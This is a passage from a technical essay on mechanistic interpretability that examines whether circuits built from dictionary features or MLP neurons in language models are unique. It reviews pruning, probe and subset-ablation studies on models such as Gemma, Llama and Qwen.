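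When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few of the features were stable across training runs, though the features' automatic descriptions could still get high scores. So stability reflects something the model has learned, even if it can't show that the model computes with the exact features that recur.

The remaining option is to use subspaces as nodes. If the whole plane is one node, P and Q give the same graph, with a single edge that reads the plane along (0.8, 0.6). Fel and colleagues' block for curves of every orientation is a node of this kind. But it is hard to decide how large a subspace should be. The region that the unstable features of GPT-2 share has hundreds of dimensions, while an attention head in GPT-2 small writes to only 64. If that region were a single node, it would be coarser than the attention heads that features were meant to improve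 on. Dividing it into smaller blocks would make the graph easier to read, but someone would again have to decide where the divisions go. Using neurons as nodes avoids that decision, because the architecture fixes them in advance.

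## Alternative circuits within one fixed set of features or neurons

If two research groups use the same dictionary and the same prompts, any difference between their circuits must come from the choice of subgraph, as it does for attention heads. Researchers have tested for such differences much less than they have tested whether dictionaries are stable.

### One feature pathway can look like two circuits of heads

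A search over heads has to keep or drop each head whole, including any effects unrelated to the task. Suppose head H adds 3 to the logit difference through a feature the task needs and subtracts 1 through an unrelated feature. Heads K and L add 1 each. The full model scores 4, and a circuit passes if it scores at least 3.

If the nodes are heads, H alone scores 2 and fails, but adding either K or L makes it pass, so there are two minimal circuits. If the nodes are features, the task feature alone scores 3 and passes, and nothing passes without it, so there is only one minimal circuit. The two circuits of heads were different descriptions of the same pathway.

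Real heads may resemble H, since Ahmad and colleagues found that IOI uses only a few of the directions in the name movers. Bayat Makou and colleagues propose, but have not run, a version of their copying experiment with SAE or transcoder features. It would test whether the circuits still differ in structure but not in function.

### Features can be redundant too

The example works because only one feature does what the task needs. If two features can each do it, they form the same kind of OR as the heads described earlier, and either feature passes on its own. Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the Dallas prompt shows something similar, with one route to "Austin" that goes through Texas and another that bypasses it.

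Dictionaries also contain near-duplicate features. If three features for the letter D each add 1 to the output and a circuit needs a total of 2 to pass, any two of them are enough, which gives three circuits with no real difference between them. Merging the three features into a supernode would remove this ambiguity.

Having more nodes to choose from also makes it more likely that two circuits will match by coincidence. With 156 heads and MLP blocks, the counting argument showed that at least two circuits of 20 parts must match on 15 prompts. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 features from 10,000, so under the same assumptions at least two circuits must match on 38 prompts.

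Many of these matches would be trivial, though. If most of the features in the pool have almost no effect, two circuits can differ in many nodes and still share every node that matters.

### Partial tests on features

I found no study that directly tests whether a task has only one circuit of features. Such a test would fix the dictionary, the prompts and the passing score, then either list every subset of features that passes or repeat a search while penalising features chosen in an earlier run. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* does the latter for edges between components.

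Error nodes would complicate the test. If circuits are allowed to keep them, two circuits with no features in common could both rely on the same unexplained part of the activations. Excluding them might leave no faithful circuit to find, because Marks and colleagues saw performance fall severely without the residual stream's error nodes.

The closest experiment on transcoder features, *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026), varies only the pruning. Parekh built one attribution graph per prompt and pruned it with nine pairs of node and edge thresholds. Some pairs kept few nodes but many of their edges, and others did the opposite. The prompts were short factual questions, 50 for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. The average edge overlap between two prunings of the same graph was only 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama.

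Most of the disagreement behind these low figures seems to be about weak edges, so they are weaker evidence of ambiguity than they look. Only about one in 40 of the edges that survived at least one pruning survived all nine, but those edges held 81% of the full graph's total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Differences in size also lower the overlap. If one pruning keeps a third as many edges as another, their overlap can't exceed 0.33, even if the larger one contains every edge of the smaller.

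To test whether the common part matters, Parekh patched its nodes with activations from a prompt with a different answer. This shifted the output towards the other answer by 57% as much as patching every node that survived any pruning. Patching the same number of random nodes gave 20%. But Parekh did not run each pruned graph alone, so it is unknown how many of the nine would pass a faithfulness test.

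Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* They traced cross-layer transcoder features to a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept such as toxicity from the residual stream. The graphs differed across 100 prompts per concept, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. They describe this as many circuits that share one core.

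The evidence for a core is fairly weak, because a feature has to appear in many prompts to predict the score well, and a random feature rarely appears. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases but responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect the type of text. Since each prompt gave only one graph, the experiment can't show whether a second set of features would have explained the same prompt.

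The experiment shows why alternative circuits have to be compared on the same output. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Removing the features found only in the token's graph changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8. The two circuits explain different outputs on the same prompts, so they are not alternatives.

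### Neurons need no dictionary

Another way to fix the nodes is to use the neurons in the MLP blocks. Researchers who study the same model then start with the same neurons, whatever random seeds they use. The neurons also reproduce each block's output exactly, so this part of the graph has no error nodes. Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, the neurons are not arbitrary, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately and rotating them would change what the model computes.

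The usual objections to building circuits from neurons are that neurons are polysemantic and that a circuit would need too many of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* disputes the second, using Llama 3.1 8B and the four agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues. Circuits built from the activations inside each MLP block were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the block's output, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

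A different scoring method, relevance patching (RelP), closed the rest of the gap. Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies a node's change in activation by a gradient. But when computing the gradient, it holds the attention weights and normalisation factors constant and treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number. For example, if a function turns an input of 2 into 1.8, RelP uses a slope of 0.9, whatever the function's real slope is at that point. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

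A list of 200 neurons is short enough to study, but the graph of connections is too large to read. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

They also repeated the Dallas example in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups that matched the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoders in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals.

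It is encouraging that the results agree across two models and two kinds of node, but choosing 23 of the 257 neurons by their descriptions makes it easier to find the expected groups. The researchers did not look for other sets of neurons that would explain the same answers.

Other results make neurons look less efficient. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits averaging 226 SAE features were about as necessary and as specific to their tasks as circuits averaging 2,242 neurons. Part of this difference in size comes from the selection rule, which took the top tenth of all neurons but only the top tenth of the features with a nonzero score on each prompt. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that attribution graphs made of neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs made with the public Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than graphs made with TopK transcoders.

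Using neurons removes the differences that come from a dictionary's seed, size and training method, but not those that come from the scoring method. When Li and Subramani scored the same neurons on the same tasks with EAP-IG and with RelP, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.16. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size would share about 28% of their neurons.

On average, removing a circuit found by either method reduced accuracy more than removing random neurons did, by about half of the model's original accuracy. This is the most direct sign that one fixed list of neurons can yield quite different circuits for one task. It doesn't show that the task has two sufficient circuits, because removing the neurons common to both might cause most of the damage, and neither circuit had to do the task alone.

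### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Demonstrations with neurons often change a whole group at once. For example, Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary, and whether separate parts of it could have the same effect.

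The main experiment used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counted as flipped if the logit of "Simba" then exceeded that of "Scar".

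Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |

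Flipping an answer never required the whole group of neurons. For 17 of the 28 questions whose answers the full group flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. Yavuz identified these pairs from the logits and did not check what text the model would generate.

The pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They appeared in 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer originally led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz treats this link as exploratory, having chosen the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen.

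Such a link would follow if the neurons' contributions simply added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the answer by 1 logit. If the right answer leads by 2.5 logits, any three neurons can flip it, and the group contains four non-overlapping sets of three. If it leads by 7.5, a flip takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. The neurons work the same way in both cases, so the number of alternatives partly measures how close the model was to changing its answer.

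Additive effects explain most of the variation between subsets, but probably not every pair of separate subsets that each flip the answer. To flip the answer, a subset must shift it by more than its original lead, so if the effects of two such subsets add, together they must shift it by more than twice the lead. Seven questions were common to all three models. On these, the median shift from Gemma's full group was 1.8 times the lead, so the shift could have exceeded twice the lead on at most three of them. But five had separate subsets that each flipped the answer. On at least two questions, then, either the subsets' effects overlapped, as in an OR, or other neurons in the group pushed the answer the other way.

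### When zeros and resampled values disagree

In an earlier experiment, Yavuz found alternative subsets in a group of neurons that seemed to carry no information about the particular question. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities, such as Paris and Stockholm, when asked for a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had no effect. When a subset needed at least half the group's effect to count, the group had between 15 and 306 minimal subsets, depending on the question. For eight of the ten questions, at least two of these subsets had no neurons in common.

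But replacing the same 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed the lead by no more than about 1%. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them removed a nearly constant value. Zero and resample ablation differ in the same way for A = x + 3 in the small graph. The neurons might still help the model handle questions with two options, since all the prompts had that format. But a researcher who used only zero ablation could have reported many alternative circuits for recalling capitals, even though the neurons showed no sign of distinguishing one capital from another.

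The groups in the two-step experiment depend on the question. The subsets kept almost the same ranking on other phrasings of the same question, with correlations of 0.97 or 0.98, but the same neurons had little effect on different questions. Part of the flip comes from disruption, since patching the neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead. The neurons therefore do more than carry "Simba" to the output, and some of the separate subsets may work mainly by disrupting "Scar".

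### Why a group of neurons is not yet a circuit

Yavuz says explicitly that these experiments don't recover the connections of a circuit. The groups have no edges, and the interventions affect only the last token, so whatever the model computed at earlier positions stays in place. The rest of the model also keeps running, so a subset that can redirect the answer to "Simba" need not be able to produce "Scar" when everything else is ablated, as faithfulness requires. The search covered only 12 neurons per question, chosen mostly for their strong individual effects, so there may be other flipping sets outside that group.

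Missing edges matter most for the separate subsets. Suppose neuron A feeds neuron B, and B feeds the output. Patching A flips the answer because it changes B, and patching B flips it directly. The subsets {A} and {B} share no neuron, but A and B are consecutive steps in one pathway. Neither subset would pass a test that keeps only the selected nodes, because the pathway needs both neurons.

One could check for this by patching A while holding B at its original value. If the answer no longer flips, A acts through B, and the two belong to the same circuit. If it still flips, A has a route to the output that doesn't depend on B.
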